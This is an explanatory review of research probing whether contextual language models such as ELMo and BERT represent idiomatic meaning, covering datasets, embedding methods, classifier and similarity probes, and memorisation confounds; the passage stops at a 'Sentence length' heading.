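# Do contextual language models such as ELMo and BERT represent idiomatic meaning? What probing studies have found

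## What does it mean for a language model to represent an idiom?

An idiom is a conventional expression whose meaning people cannot reliably work out from the meanings of its words. For example, "kick the bucket" means to die. Many idioms can also be used literally. "Blow the whistle" is literal when a referee does it at a football match and idiomatic when an employee does it to expose a fraud. An expression with both an idiomatic and a literal sense is called a potentially idiomatic expression.

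A language model is a computer program that learns, from large amounts of text, to predict missing or upcoming words. To make a prediction, it computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each word. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors, and researchers treat these vectors as approximations of meaning. ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, so they could in principle represent "blow the whistle" differently in a sentence about a match and in one about fraud. Researchers have to test whether they do, and whether the vector in the fraud sentence has anything to do with exposing wrongdoing.

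The usual way to represent a longer text is to combine the vectors of its words. This works well for most phrases but may fail for idioms. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "eager beaver", which means an enthusiastic and hard-working person. Combining the vectors of its two words risks producing something closer to "impatient rodent". According to *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024), a model that handles such expressions well would need to pick up what each word contributes, including rare and figurative senses, weigh those contributions by how literal the expression is, and then adjust the result to the sentence.

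### Degrees of idiomaticity

Much of the controlled work uses noun compounds, two-word expressions that work as a noun. Compounds vary in idiomaticity, the degree to which an expression's meaning cannot be worked out from the meanings of its words. A research project is a project that consists of research. A grandfather clock is a clock, but the meaning doesn't involve a grandfather. A gravy train is an easy way of making money, and the meaning involves neither gravy nor a train. Because idiomaticity is a continuum, a yes-or-no label is often unsuitable for a compound.

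To measure where compounds fall on the continuum, Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns*, collected ratings for 90 English compounds. Separate tasks asked how literal the whole phrase was, how literally the first word was used in it, and how literally the second was. Thirty crowd workers did each task, which gave 8,100 ratings. For each compound, every worker saw the same five example sentences from a large web corpus, chose the definition that fitted the examples most often, and rated the compound only in that sense. The researchers then removed workers whose ratings disagreed with everyone else's, and individual ratings far from a task's average. The compositionality score is the mean of the remaining ratings, on a scale from 0 (fully idiomatic) to 5 (fully literal). Later studies adopted both the scale and the procedure.

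| Compound | First word | Second word | Whole phrase | Spread of whole-phrase ratings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| research project | 4.90 | 4.53 | 4.82 | 0.38 |
| brass ring | 3.73 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 1.84 |
| grandfather clock | 0.43 | 5.00 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| zebra crossing | 0.76 | 4.61 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| gravy train | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

A weighted sum of the two word ratings accounts for about 94% of the variation in the whole-phrase ratings, so people's sense of the whole depends heavily on their sense of the parts. But the word ratings don't fully determine the phrase rating. "Zebra crossing" and "grandfather clock" have similar word ratings, yet the whole-phrase rating for "grandfather clock" is twice as high.

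A middling score can come from a compound that is half literal or from raters who disagreed. "Brass ring" can mean a ring made of brass or a coveted prize, and its ratings have one of the widest spreads in the set. Raters also disagreed a fair amount in general. Reddy and colleagues compared annotators using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items and runs from −1 to 1. The average for whole phrases was 0.52. The mean of thirty ratings is steadier than any one person's rating, but it still averages over real disagreement.

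Also, the raters were asked about literalness, which is only one way an expression can be analysable. Flor, Liu and Feldman (2025), in *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research*, point to "spill the beans", where "spill" matches "reveal" and "beans" matches "secrets". "Kick the bucket" has no such matching parts. A rater judging literalness would presumably score both idioms near zero.

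### An expression in general and an expression in a sentence

The ratings by Reddy and colleagues describe each compound in general, at what linguists call the type level. Token-level ratings describe one occurrence in one sentence. To find out how much the difference matters, Garcia, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Representations of Idiomaticity in Vector Models*, asked people to rate 280 English compounds in three sentences each, with at least ten ratings per sentence. "Disc jockey" scored 1.25 at the type level. At the token level, it scored 1.2 in a sentence about a skilled disc jockey, 1.7 in an advertisement for party entertainers, and 2.5 in a sentence about wedding disc jockey equipment.

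Shifts like that were too small to change the general ordering. Averaged over the three sentences, the token-level scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the older type-level scores. But the three sentences for each compound all use it in the same sense, so the high correlation is weak evidence about expressions that switch between a literal and an idiomatic meaning. Even people sometimes have trouble with the switch. Some raters marked "brass ring" as idiomatic in a sentence about a drawer pull, possibly because the better-known meaning interfered.

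Studies of the switch between literal and idiomatic meaning use another kind of data, with many sentences per expression, each labelled either literal or idiomatic. The largest English collection, MAGPIE (2020), has 1,756 expressions in more than 50,000 contexts. An older one, VNC-Tokens, covers verb-noun combinations. In one MAGPIE passage, a sunflower turns its flower head towards the light, and three quarters of the judgements were for a literal use of "turn head". A study may therefore have fine-grained ratings for expressions in general or yes-or-no labels for individual uses, but rarely both for the same material.

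### From one vector per word to one vector per use

Before 2018 most systems relied on static embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), the best known, derive a word's vector from the words that appear near it across a whole corpus, so a single vector combines all its senses. The words in "gold mine" therefore get the same vectors whether the phrase refers to an actual mine or a source of wealth.

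A contextual embedding is a vector computed for a word in its particular sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ELMo, illustrated this with the word "play". In GloVe, the words nearest to "play" include "playing", "game", "players" and "football". With ELMo, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball came from another sentence about fielding, and the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about Broadway came from a sentence about actors and their roles. If context can separate two senses of a word, it might also separate two senses of a phrase. This is harder because the idiomatic sense belongs to the whole phrase and may not be a sense of any of its words.

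In the sentence "He is a wet blanket", a wet blanket is someone who spoils other people's fun. ELMo first computes a vector of 512 numbers for each word from its spelling alone, so at this stage "wet" has the same vector in every sentence. It then passes these vectors to LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, a type of recurrent network that processes words one at a time and updates a running state at each step. One network runs from left to right and learns to predict the next word. Its state at "wet" depends on "He is a wet", and its target is "blanket". A separate network runs from right to left and learns to predict the preceding word. Its state at "wet" depends on "blanket" and "wet", and its target is "a".

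ELMo then joins the two states, 512 numbers from each direction, into one vector of 1,024. A second pair of networks repeats the process on the first pair's output, so each word ends up with three layers of vectors, one from spelling and two from context. The two directions run separately throughout, so the left-to-right half of the vector for "wet" contains nothing about "blanket". Peters and colleagues found the upper contextual layer slightly better for telling word senses apart and the lower one slightly better for parts of speech. Systems that build on ELMo therefore ordinarily learn how much weight to give each layer for their own task. Tests without training can't learn these weights, and in its probing studies the Garcia group put the three layers end to end.

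Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced BERT some months later. It splits text into subwords, using a vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces, and a word outside that vocabulary becomes several pieces. Multilingual BERT splits "blanket" into "blank" and "et", as *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models* (Garcia, Vieira and colleagues, 2021) notes in its work on this expression. Our sentence becomes six pieces, or eight positions with the special markers that BERT adds at the start and end.

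Each piece begins with a vector that is the sum of one vector for the piece, one for its position, and one for which of two possible text segments it belongs to. The base model has twelve layers, each of which gives every position a new vector of 768 numbers. The central operation in a layer is attention, which computes a set of weights for each position over all positions in the sentence and uses them to mix their vectors. After one layer, the vector at "wet" can already contain information from "blank" and "et", and vice versa. Each layer runs attention twelve times in parallel with different weights, then passes the results through a small network. The large version of BERT, which several of the idiom studies use, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

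BERT is trained to fill gaps in text. The training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them behind a marker, and adjusts the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's GPT, where each word can attend only to the text on its left. Most later generative models follow GPT, so in them the vector for "wet" in "wet blanket" cannot depend on "blanket", and only the vector at the end of the expression can draw on both words.

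The model is never given a definition of "wet blanket". If its vectors capture the idiomatic meaning, it is because the phrase appears among different words from those around mentions of actual blankets. The model can also do well on the training task by storing the fact that "blanket" often follows "wet", which doesn't require learning what the idiom means.

### Pooling and cosine similarity

ELMo produces a vector for each word and BERT produces one for each word piece, so to get a single vector for an idiom, researchers pool several vectors, usually by averaging them. For "wet blanket", they average two word vectors in ELMo and three piece vectors in BERT, whose vocabulary splits "blanket" in two. If the average weights the pieces equally, "blanket" makes up two thirds of the result. A sentence vector is the average over all the words in the sentence. One alternative is the vector at BERT's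 start marker, which its makers intended for classifying whole sentences, but Devlin and colleagues caution that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model has been trained further on a specific task.

Researchers also have to choose which layers to use. The two Garcia studies and He and colleagues all report results from BERT's last four layers. He and colleagues also tried several other ways of pooling, including taking the largest or smallest value in each coordinate, and got similar results.

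To compare two pooled vectors x and y, nearly everyone uses cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the inner product, which multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in a vector does not change the result, because the formula divides by the vectors' lengths.

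Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model used only three coordinates and gave "wet blanket" the vector (3, 4, 0), "loser" the vector (0, 4, 3) and "damp cloak" the vector (4, 3, 0). All three have length 5. The inner product of "wet blanket" and "loser" is 0 + 16 + 0 = 16, so their cosine is 16/25 = 0.64. The inner product of "wet blanket" and "damp cloak" is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. This model places the idiom closer to "damp cloak", which is near its literal meaning, than to "loser", which is near its idiomatic one. Raw cosines are harder to interpret in real models, because the vectors tend to crowd into a narrow region (anisotropy) and even unrelated phrases can have high cosines.

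### Two families of test

A probe is an experiment on a model's vectors. Idiom researchers use two main kinds, which differ in whether anything gets trained.

A classifier probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as idiomatic use, from a model's vectors while the model's own weights stay fixed. Tan and Jiang (2021), in *Does BERT Understand Idioms?*, ran one on MAGPIE. They passed each context through BERT, condensed the vectors of the potentially idiomatic expression into a single vector with a small recurrent network, and trained a classifier to label the expression "literal" or "idiomatic". No expression appeared in both the training and test data (an unseen-expression split), so the classifier could not succeed by memorising that "spill the beans" is usually idiomatic. Its accuracy was around 90%.

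If such a probe succeeds, the vectors contain information that correlates with idiomatic use and that a classifier can extract. This information may be something other than the idiom's meaning.

A similarity probe involves no training. The researcher changes words in a controlled way and checks whether the vectors change as a competent speaker would expect. Garcia and colleagues used minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the expression under test. They paired "he is a wet blanket" with "he is a loser", which keeps the meaning, and with "he is a damp cloak", which replaces each word with a synonym but loses the meaning. A model that represents the idiom should give a high cosine similarity for "loser" and a clearly lower one for "damp cloak". For a literal compound, both substitutes should score fairly high. Garcia and colleagues tested ELMo, BERT and two BERT variants on English and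 Portuguese and concluded that none of them represented idiomaticity accurately. He and colleagues extended the method to 32,200 sentences and newer systems, including Meta's LLaMA 2 and an OpenAI embedding model, and reached the same conclusion in 2024.

Similarity probes have no trained classifier that could produce the result by itself, but they depend on assumptions, which He and colleagues state openly. They assume that vectors approximate meaning, that a phrase's meaning is the sum or average of its word vectors, and that similar meanings have similar vectors. The averaging assumption seems the most open to doubt. A similarity probe would miss the sense of "wet blanket" if a model held it in a form that averaging destroys, or in a few coordinates that hardly affect the cosine. A failed similarity probe is therefore strong evidence about how the vectors behave in ordinary use, where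 people average them and take cosines, but weaker evidence that the information is absent.

### Three different claims

"BERT represents idioms" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Representing an idiom can mean that the model's vectors show whether a given use of an expression is idiomatic. This is a yes-or-no question about individual uses (tokens), so classifier probes are the natural test.

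Representing an idiom can mean placing it near its idiomatic meaning, so that the vector for "wet blanket" is close to those for "loser" or "killjoy". Detecting idiomatic use is not enough to show this. A model could have one coordinate that rises whenever a word fits oddly with its neighbours. A classifier could use that coordinate to detect idiomatic use with high accuracy, even if "wet blanket" was otherwise still close to "damp cloak". Tan and Jiang ran both kinds of test on the same BERT and found roughly this gap. A classifier distinguished idiomatic from literal use with 90% accuracy. They also ranked candidate paraphrases for idioms in context by cosine similarity. The correct paraphrase ranked higher than expected by chance, but performance was still low. This may be partly because finding paraphrases is hard in general, since ordinary multiword phrases did not reliably do better.

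It can also mean that the vectors reflect how idiomatic people find an expression. The usual test compares the vector of the whole compound with a combination of the vectors of its separate words. "Research project" should lie close to "research" plus "project", and "gravy train" should lie far from "gravy" plus "train". The researcher then computes the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the human compositionality scores. A model could do well on this test and still represent the meaning incorrectly, because its vector for "gravy train" might be far from "gravy" and "train" but no nearer to "easy money".

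Researchers hope to find a positive correlation between similarity and human compositionality scores when they compare a compound with its parts, but in the paraphrase tests the ideal correlation is about zero. A compound should be close to its synonym however idiomatic it is, so "grey matter" should be as close to "brain" as "economic aid" is to "financial assistance". Garcia and colleagues found moderate positive correlations for most models, which means that more idiomatic compounds tended to lie further from their synonyms.

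## Can idiomatic and literal uses be told apart from a model's vectors?

Most of the evidence that language models represent idioms concerns whether a model's vectors can be used to tell idiomatic uses from literal ones. Since 2016, researchers have trained classifiers to do this with sentence vectors, static embeddings, ELMo, BERT and multilingual models. The classifiers usually beat simple baselines, though the margin depends a lot on the data and on whether the expression appeared in the classifier's training data.

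### The experiment

*Shapley Idioms* (Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) illustrates the task with "blow top", which means losing one's temper in "If you blow your top, they'll nick you double quick" but describes cooling a drink in "He blew the top of his tea and sipped it". Annotators label hundreds or thousands of such sentences as either idiomatic, like the first, or literal, like the second.

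The researcher then runs each sentence through the language model and keeps one vector for it. Suppose this is the average of BERT's final-layer vectors for "blow" and "top", which has 768 numbers, x₁ to x₇₆₈. The simplest classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

and answers "idiomatic" if s is above zero and "literal" otherwise. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the answers match the labels on the training sentences as well as possible. BERT itself stays frozen. Finally, the researcher runs the classifier on held-out sentences, which played no part in the training, and scores its answers.

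A high score means that idiomatic uses tend to lie on one side of a flat boundary in the 768-dimensional space and literal uses on the other. A larger classifier can learn a more complicated boundary, but then it is harder to tell how much of the score is due to BERT's vectors.

Studies report either accuracy, the share of sentences labelled correctly, or F1. F1 combines precision P, the share of the sentences labelled idiomatic that really are, with recall R, the share of the idiomatic sentences that the classifier finds:

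F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Accuracy and F1 both need a baseline. If 69% of the test sentences are idiomatic, a program that always answers "idiomatic" has an accuracy of 69%. Its F1 is even higher, at 0.82, because its recall is perfect and its precision is 0.69.

### The labelled sentences

VNC-Tokens, the older of the two main English collections, has 2,984 sentences from the British National Corpus. They cover 56 verb-noun combinations, such as "blow whistle", "hit road" and "see star" (articles and inflections are omitted). Annotators labelled each sentence idiomatic, literal or unknown. In half of the expressions one sense heavily outnumbers the other, so *Idiom Token Classification using Sentential Distributed Semantics* (Salton, Ross and Kelleher, 2016) and several later studies used only the other 28. That left 1,205 usable sentences.

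Even this "balanced" half has 749 idiomatic and 456 literal sentences, and individual expressions can be very lopsided. "Find foot" is idiomatic in 48 of 53 sentences, and "hit wall" in only 7 of 63.

MAGPIE is much bigger. Flor and colleagues count 56,622 instances in it, about 32 per expression. It includes many grammatical types besides verb-noun combinations, and it has enough expressions that researchers can set some aside for testing and still have plenty to train on. Most uses are idiomatic here too.

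### Sentence vectors and averaged word vectors

Salton and colleagues worked before ELMo and BERT existed. They used Skip-Thought, a 2015 model in which a recurrent network compresses a sentence into one vector, and two more networks learn to generate the previous and next sentences from it. The vector therefore has to contain some information about the kind of text that surrounds the sentence. Earlier idiom classifiers had often relied on whole paragraphs of context, and the researchers hoped that the Skip-Thought vector of a single sentence would be enough.

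They first trained a separate classifier for each of four expressions and compared the results with a 2014 system by Peng, Feldman and Vylomova that used several paragraphs. The best single-sentence classifiers matched that system on "lose head" and "make scene", and did slightly better on "blow whistle" (F1 of 0.62 against 0.61). On "take heart" they scored well below it (0.85 against 0.96). But 46 of the 51 test sentences for "take heart" were idiomatic, so always answering "idiomatic" would have scored 0.95.

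The more important experiment used one classifier for all 28 expressions. Salton and colleagues trained it on 917 sentences and tested it on 288, keeping each expression's ratio of idiomatic to literal uses the same in both sets. The average F1 was 0.83. Always answering "idiomatic" would average about 0.74 on the test sentences, so the vectors helped, but by less than 0.83 alone suggests. The classifier did badly on "see star", with an F1 of about 0.15. Only 5 of that expression's 61 sentences are idiomatic, so the classifier had very few idiomatic examples to learn from.

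Two years later, King and Cook (2018) got better results with a simpler method in *Leveraging distributed representations and lexico-syntactic fixedness for token-level prediction of the idiomaticity*. They averaged the static Word2Vec embeddings of all the words in a sentence and trained a linear classifier on the averages. VNC-Tokens has a development set and a test set of 14 expressions each. Accuracy was 83.0% on the development expressions and 80.4% on the test expressions, compared with 80.3% and 78.6% for Skip-Thought. The difference on the test expressions just missed statistical significance. Word2Vec still outperformed Skip-Thought when King and Cook retrained it on the books used to train Skip-Thought.

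King and Cook compared two ways of summarising a sentence and tested neither ELMo nor BERT, so their result doesn't show that static vectors are better than contextual ones, though people sometimes read it that way. Their scores also can't be compared directly with those of Salton and colleagues, who merged the two halves of the data and reported F1. King and Cook kept the halves apart, randomly split each into training and test sentences ten times, and reported accuracy averaged over expressions. In both studies, every test expression also appeared in training.

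Static vectors work even though "see" and "stars" have the same vectors in every sentence, because most of the difference comes from the words around them. One of King and Cook's examples has a football team "seeing stars" after conceding two early goals, and another tells the reader to look into the night sky. An average over the whole sentence includes the vector for "goals" in the first case and "sky" in the second.

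Grammar also gives a strong clue. "See stars" normally has its idiomatic sense only when the verb is active and the noun is plural with no article. "See the stars" and "see a star" are usually about astronomy. Fazly, Cook and Stevenson had turned this into a rule in 2009. They counted how often each verb-noun pair occurs in eleven grammatical patterns and computed, for each pattern,

z = (f − f̄) / s

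where f is the pair's frequency in that pattern, and f̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its frequencies over all eleven. A pattern with z above 1 counts as a canonical form. The rule labels a use idiomatic if it is in canonical form and literal if not. With no training on labelled sentences, it was 74.9% accurate on King and Cook's test expressions. Adding it to the averaged Word2Vec vector as one extra number, 1 for canonical and 0 otherwise, raised accuracy from 80.4% to 85.2%. The averaged vector evidently lacked some of this grammatical information.

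Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found that BERT outperforms Skip-Thought with the same kind of classifier. The gain was small on expressions the classifier had been trained on (F1 of 0.90 against 0.88, counting all test sentences equally) and larger on other expressions (0.85 against 0.80).

### Frozen vectors from ELMo and BERT

*Still a Pain in the Neck* (Shwartz and Dagan, 2019) was an early broad comparison of static and contextual embeddings on phrases. It tested ELMo, BERT and OpenAI's first GPT against the static embeddings Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText. Shwartz and Dagan froze all the vectors and trained only a simple model on top of them, so that its success could be attributed to the vectors.

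One of their six tasks is to decide whether a word in a noun compound is literal. In "flea market", "market" is literal and "flea" is not. They took the labels from word ratings collected by Reddy and colleagues, counted scores of 4 or more as literal and 2 or less as non-literal, and dropped the rest. This gave only 72 examples of each, so they added about 3,000 literal examples from another collection, then cut the literal ones to at most four for each non-literal one. The example sentences came from Wikipedia. No second noun appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier trained on "flea market" would not be tested on another kind of market.

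Two other tasks concern verbs. In one, the classifier must recognise when a verb and a preposition form a unit with its own meaning, as in "carry on". In the other, it must recognise phrases like "make a decision", where the noun supplies nearly all the meaning.

The contextual embeddings beat the static ones, and on the tasks about shifted meaning they did about as well as people. Miletić and Schulte im Walde put accuracy on the literalness tasks at 80–90%. It was about 30 points lower on two tasks that require unstated meaning, such as knowing that olive oil is made of olives but baby oil is for babies, or that "hot" refers to temperature in "hot tea" but not in "hot debate". So ELMo's and BERT's vectors captured shifts in a word's meaning much better than they captured what a phrase left implicit.

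In the noun-compound task, Shwartz and Dagan attached sentences to compounds that people had already rated, and assumed that the label did not depend on the sentence. Each compound therefore keeps the same label in every sentence, so good scores are little evidence that a model's vectors can separate literal from idiomatic uses of the same expression. *MICE* (2020) provides better evidence for ELMo because it used expressions with both kinds of use. Neural networks trained on ELMo or BERT vectors did much better than existing approaches and could detect idiomatic uses of expressions missing from the training data.

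Kurfalı and Östling (2020), in *Disambiguation of Potentially Idiomatic Expressions with Contextual Embeddings*, came closest to the minimal experiment. They averaged the frozen final-layer BERT vectors of the expression's own word pieces and trained a single-layer classifier like the one above. "Broke a leg" is more likely to be literal than "break a leg", so a classifier could do well from the verb form alone. To prevent this, they converted the words of each expression to their dictionary forms before BERT processed the sentence. In German, where writing a verb compound as one word or two often shows which sense is meant, they always wrote it as two.

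Accuracy was 91% on 12 expressions from VNC-Tokens and 94% on 10 expressions from a 2013 shared task, where literal and idiomatic uses were almost equally common. The best earlier systems had reached about 75% and 77% on the same collections. On six German verb compounds, accuracy was 94%, compared with 88% previously. Multilingual BERT scored between 88% and 91% on the three datasets. Restoring the original word forms changed the results by only a point or two, so BERT's success did not depend on inflection.

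They then tried a method that needs no training labels. An algorithm sorted the vectors for each expression into clusters by distance, and a rule of thumb picked the idiomatic cluster as the one whose expressions were least similar to the other words in their sentences. The results were impressive for an unsupervised method on the 2013 data (79%) and VNC-Tokens (73%), but it reached only 55% on German. The vectors for "break a leg" formed usable clusters, but the rule put the wrong label on them. The German compounds often have several literal and several figurative senses, and their vectors fell into more than two groups.

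Because the expressions in these tests also appeared in training, the results leave open whether the classifiers learned something general. Tan and Jiang avoided this problem with the unseen-expression split in their MAGPIE probe, and their baselines make it possible to see what context contributes:

| Vectors used for the expression | Accuracy on MAGPIE test sentences |
|---|---|
| None (always answer "idiomatic") | 68.8% |
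| GloVe | 82.1% |
| BERT before its first layer | 81.3% |
| BERT after its last layer | 91.7% |

The GloVe classifier gets the same vectors for "spill the beans" whether someone is spilling secrets or actual beans. It can learn only which words and word forms tend to go with idiomatic use, but that alone raises accuracy from 69% to 82%. BERT's last layer raises it to 92%, removing more than half of the remaining errors. The gain from context is therefore about ten points, and comparing BERT with a coin toss would overstate it.

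Nearly all of that gain came on literal sentences. The classifier recognised 858 of the 1,511 literal test sentences (57%) with vectors from before BERT's first layer, and 1,346 (89%) with last-layer vectors. Its accuracy on idiomatic sentences stayed at 92–93%. Tan and Jiang suggest that some words appear so often in idioms that a classifier without context labels them idiomatic, and that a sentence fitting the words' ordinary meanings corrects the mistake. The remaining errors were more common where the human annotators had disagreed.

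### New expressions and new languages

Fakharian and Cook (2021), in *Contextualized Embeddings Encode Monolingual and Cross-lingual Knowledge of Idiomaticity*, tested the same models on both familiar and unfamiliar expressions. Unlike the studies with frozen vectors, they also fine-tuned BERT, adjusting its weights during training. Their scores therefore measure what BERT can learn from a few hundred labelled sentences, which may be more than its original vectors contain.

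The study used the 14 test expressions in VNC-Tokens. In one setup, the classifier trained on some sentences for each expression and was tested on others. In the other, it trained on 13 expressions and was tested on the remaining one, with each of the 14 left out in turn. RoBERTa is a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and a revised training procedure.

| Method | Accuracy, expression seen in training | Accuracy, expression not seen |
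|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Canonical-form rule | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Averaged Word2Vec (King and Cook) | 81.5% | 74.6% |
| Averaged Word2Vec plus canonical form | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| BERT | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| RoBERTa | 88.6% | 82.3% |

On familiar expressions, BERT beats the averaged static vectors by about eight points. King and Cook's finding that these vectors do better therefore holds against Skip-Thought but not against contextual models on the same data. Adding the canonical-form number helped Word2Vec a lot but made no clear difference to BERT. Fakharian and Cook conclude that contextual vectors already capture much of that grammatical information.

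All the trained methods lose accuracy on unfamiliar expressions, and BERT loses nearly 11 points. Some of this loss is expected, because choosing the more common sense of each expression would correctly label about 75% of the sentences in the test set of Salton and colleagues, but a method can't learn which sense is more common for an expression missing from its training data. Accuracy on unfamiliar expressions is still well above the 63% baseline. However, BERT's lead over averaged Word2Vec with the canonical-form number is less than a point, and BERT's accuracy varied by nearly two points between training runs. RoBERTa has a clearer lead.

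Tan and Jiang's classifier reached 92% on MAGPIE expressions it hadn't seen in training, using frozen vectors. That is about ten points more than fine-tuned RoBERTa reached here, probably because the classifier had more training data. Thirteen expressions are few to generalise from, and MAGPIE has over a hundred times as many to divide between training and testing. MAGPIE also has a higher baseline, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

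Fakharian and Cook ran the same experiments on 775 Russian sentences with 37 expressions of several grammatical types. A Russian BERT was 87.4% accurate on familiar expressions and 74.6% on unfamiliar ones, against a baseline of about 54%. They then trained multilingual BERT on one language and tested it on the other. It classified 72.4% of the Russian sentences correctly after training on the English test set, almost as good as the 73.6% it reached after training on other Russian expressions. When trained on Russian and tested on English, it was 80.1% accurate, better than when it was trained on other English expressions. This might be because the Russian data has nearly three times as many expressions.

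These results suggest that idiomatic uses in two quite different languages share something a classifier can detect, but the evidence is uneven. On the other 14 English expressions, the Russian-trained classifier reached 75.2%, barely above the 73.6% of the canonical-form rule. Idioms with near word-for-word equivalents in other languages pose a further problem, according to *MultiCoPIE for cross lingual PIE disambiguation* (2025), which tests English-trained classifiers on other languages. Italian "rompere il ghiaccio" and Catalan "trencar el gel", for example, both mean "break the ice", literally and figuratively. An idiom in a new language may therefore not be entirely new to the classifier, because multilingual models tend to give similar vectors to words with similar meanings.

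### From the label to the meaning

These experiments show that a classifier can tell from a vector whether an expression is used idiomatically or literally, but they don't yet show that the vector represents the idiom's meaning. The tests on new expressions, which are the most convincing evidence of a general ability, make this limitation more obvious. A classifier trained on Russian idioms has never had to learn what any English idiom means, so it must recognise English idioms by something that idiomatic uses share, which can't be their specific meanings because those differ from idiom to idiom.

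Tan and Jiang tried to test whether BERT captures an idiom's specific meaning by ranking paraphrases. They used 171 idioms, each in one sentence, and a pool of about 500 candidate paraphrases. For "soup up" in a sentence about making a computer run faster, the right answer was "increase the power of". BERT processed each idiom in its sentence but each candidate on its own. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a correct answer scores 1 in first place and 1/2 in second.

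BERT scored 0.163, and random ordering would score 0.013. A system that always ranked the right paraphrase about sixth out of 500 would also score 0.163. ERNIE 2.0, a model related to BERT that hides whole phrases during training, scored a little higher, at 0.202.

BERT scored only 0.104 on 176 ordinary multiword expressions. Before its first layer, ordinary phrases were much easier to match than idioms, but the later layers made ordinary phrases harder to match and left idioms about as hard as before.

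Tan and Jiang's explanation involves lexical overlap. The correct paraphrase of an idiom shared a word with the surrounding sentence more often than the correct paraphrase of an ordinary phrase did. BERT mixes information from the sentence into the idiom's vector, which could bring that vector closer to a paraphrase that shares words with the sentence. If so, part of the 0.163 comes from the surrounding sentence, and BERT may have stored less about the idiom itself than this modest score suggests.

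## What is a successful classifier picking up?

A classifier that separates idiomatic from literal uses may be relying on a representation of idiomaticity. It may also have learned which expressions are usually idiomatic, or be relying on the length or subject matter of the sentence. A large enough classifier can also learn part of the task from the labels, using little information from the language model. Researchers can test most of these explanations by changing the data or the classifier, because the expected results differ, but there is little evidence on some of them.

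### Memorised expressions and skewed labels

Lexical memorisation happens when a classifier learns only which words go with which label. VNC-Tokens makes this easy, because "find foot" is nearly always idiomatic in it and "hit wall" nearly always literal. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues publish the counts for 26 expressions (1,234 sentences), which are enough to calculate how well a simple table of each expression's more frequent sense would do without a language model. Always answering "idiomatic" gives an accuracy of 63% and an F1 of 0.77 on these sentences, while the table gives 77% and 0.83. Their BERT classifier scored 0.90 on a slightly different selection of expressions, all of which appeared in its training data, so a table could achieve most of that score.

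The labels in the Slovene collection behind *MICE* are even more skewed. It has 24,349 idiomatic sentences and 5,051 literal ones, so a classifier that always answers "idiomatic" is 83% accurate and has an F1 of 0.91. To avoid inflated scores, some researchers discard idiomatic sentences until the classes are equal. Others report AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen idiomatic sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen literal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however skewed the labels are. But a classifier can still get a high AUC by memorising how often each expression is idiomatic. If the table scores each sentence this way, it reaches an AUC of about 0.80 on the same 1,234 sentences.

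To keep a classifier from succeeding by memorising expressions, researchers can test it on expressions that were not in its training data, which is called an unseen-expression split. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues picked six of their 28 expressions at random, trained on the other 22, tested on the six, and repeated this 50 times. They report a macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for each expression, so rare and common expressions count equally. They also report a micro-averaged F1, which counts every sentence equally.

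| Vectors and classifier | Seen, macro | Seen, micro | Unseen, macro | Unseen, micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-Thought, linear | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Skip-Thought, neural network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| BERT, neural network | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Always answering "idiomatic" would give a micro F1 of roughly 0.77. On new expressions, the Skip-Thought classifiers barely beat that baseline, while BERT beats it by about 0.08. The scores also varied a good deal with the choice of the six test expressions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for BERT. Memorisation therefore inflates the scores on familiar expressions, but it can't explain all of BERT's success.

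*SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022), a later competition in which research groups tested systems on the same data, made the split part of the task. In its zero-shot setting, no test expression occurs in the training data. In its one-shot setting, the training data has at most one example of each sense of a test expression. According to *JARVix at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022), which describes one of the entries, the zero-shot training set had 4,491 samples of 236 expressions, and the one-shot set had 140 samples of 100 other expressions.

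Even when whole expressions are held out, a classifier can still rely partly on lexical memorisation, because expressions share words. Six of the 26 expressions above begin with "make". A classifier can learn that "make" tends to go with one label and apply this to a "make" expression absent from its training data, which is why the split in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) also takes the verb into account. Tan and Jiang's GloVe baseline, which ignored context, relied on similar associations between words and labels.

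Testing a classifier on a language it wasn't trained on removes nearly all the words shared by the training and test data. Swaminathan and Cook (2023), in *Token-level Identification of Multiword Expressions using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models*, tested multilingual models this way. They concluded that the models can learn information about idiomaticity that isn't specific to one language, and that using training data from other languages can improve on a model trained only on the test language.

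### Sentence length

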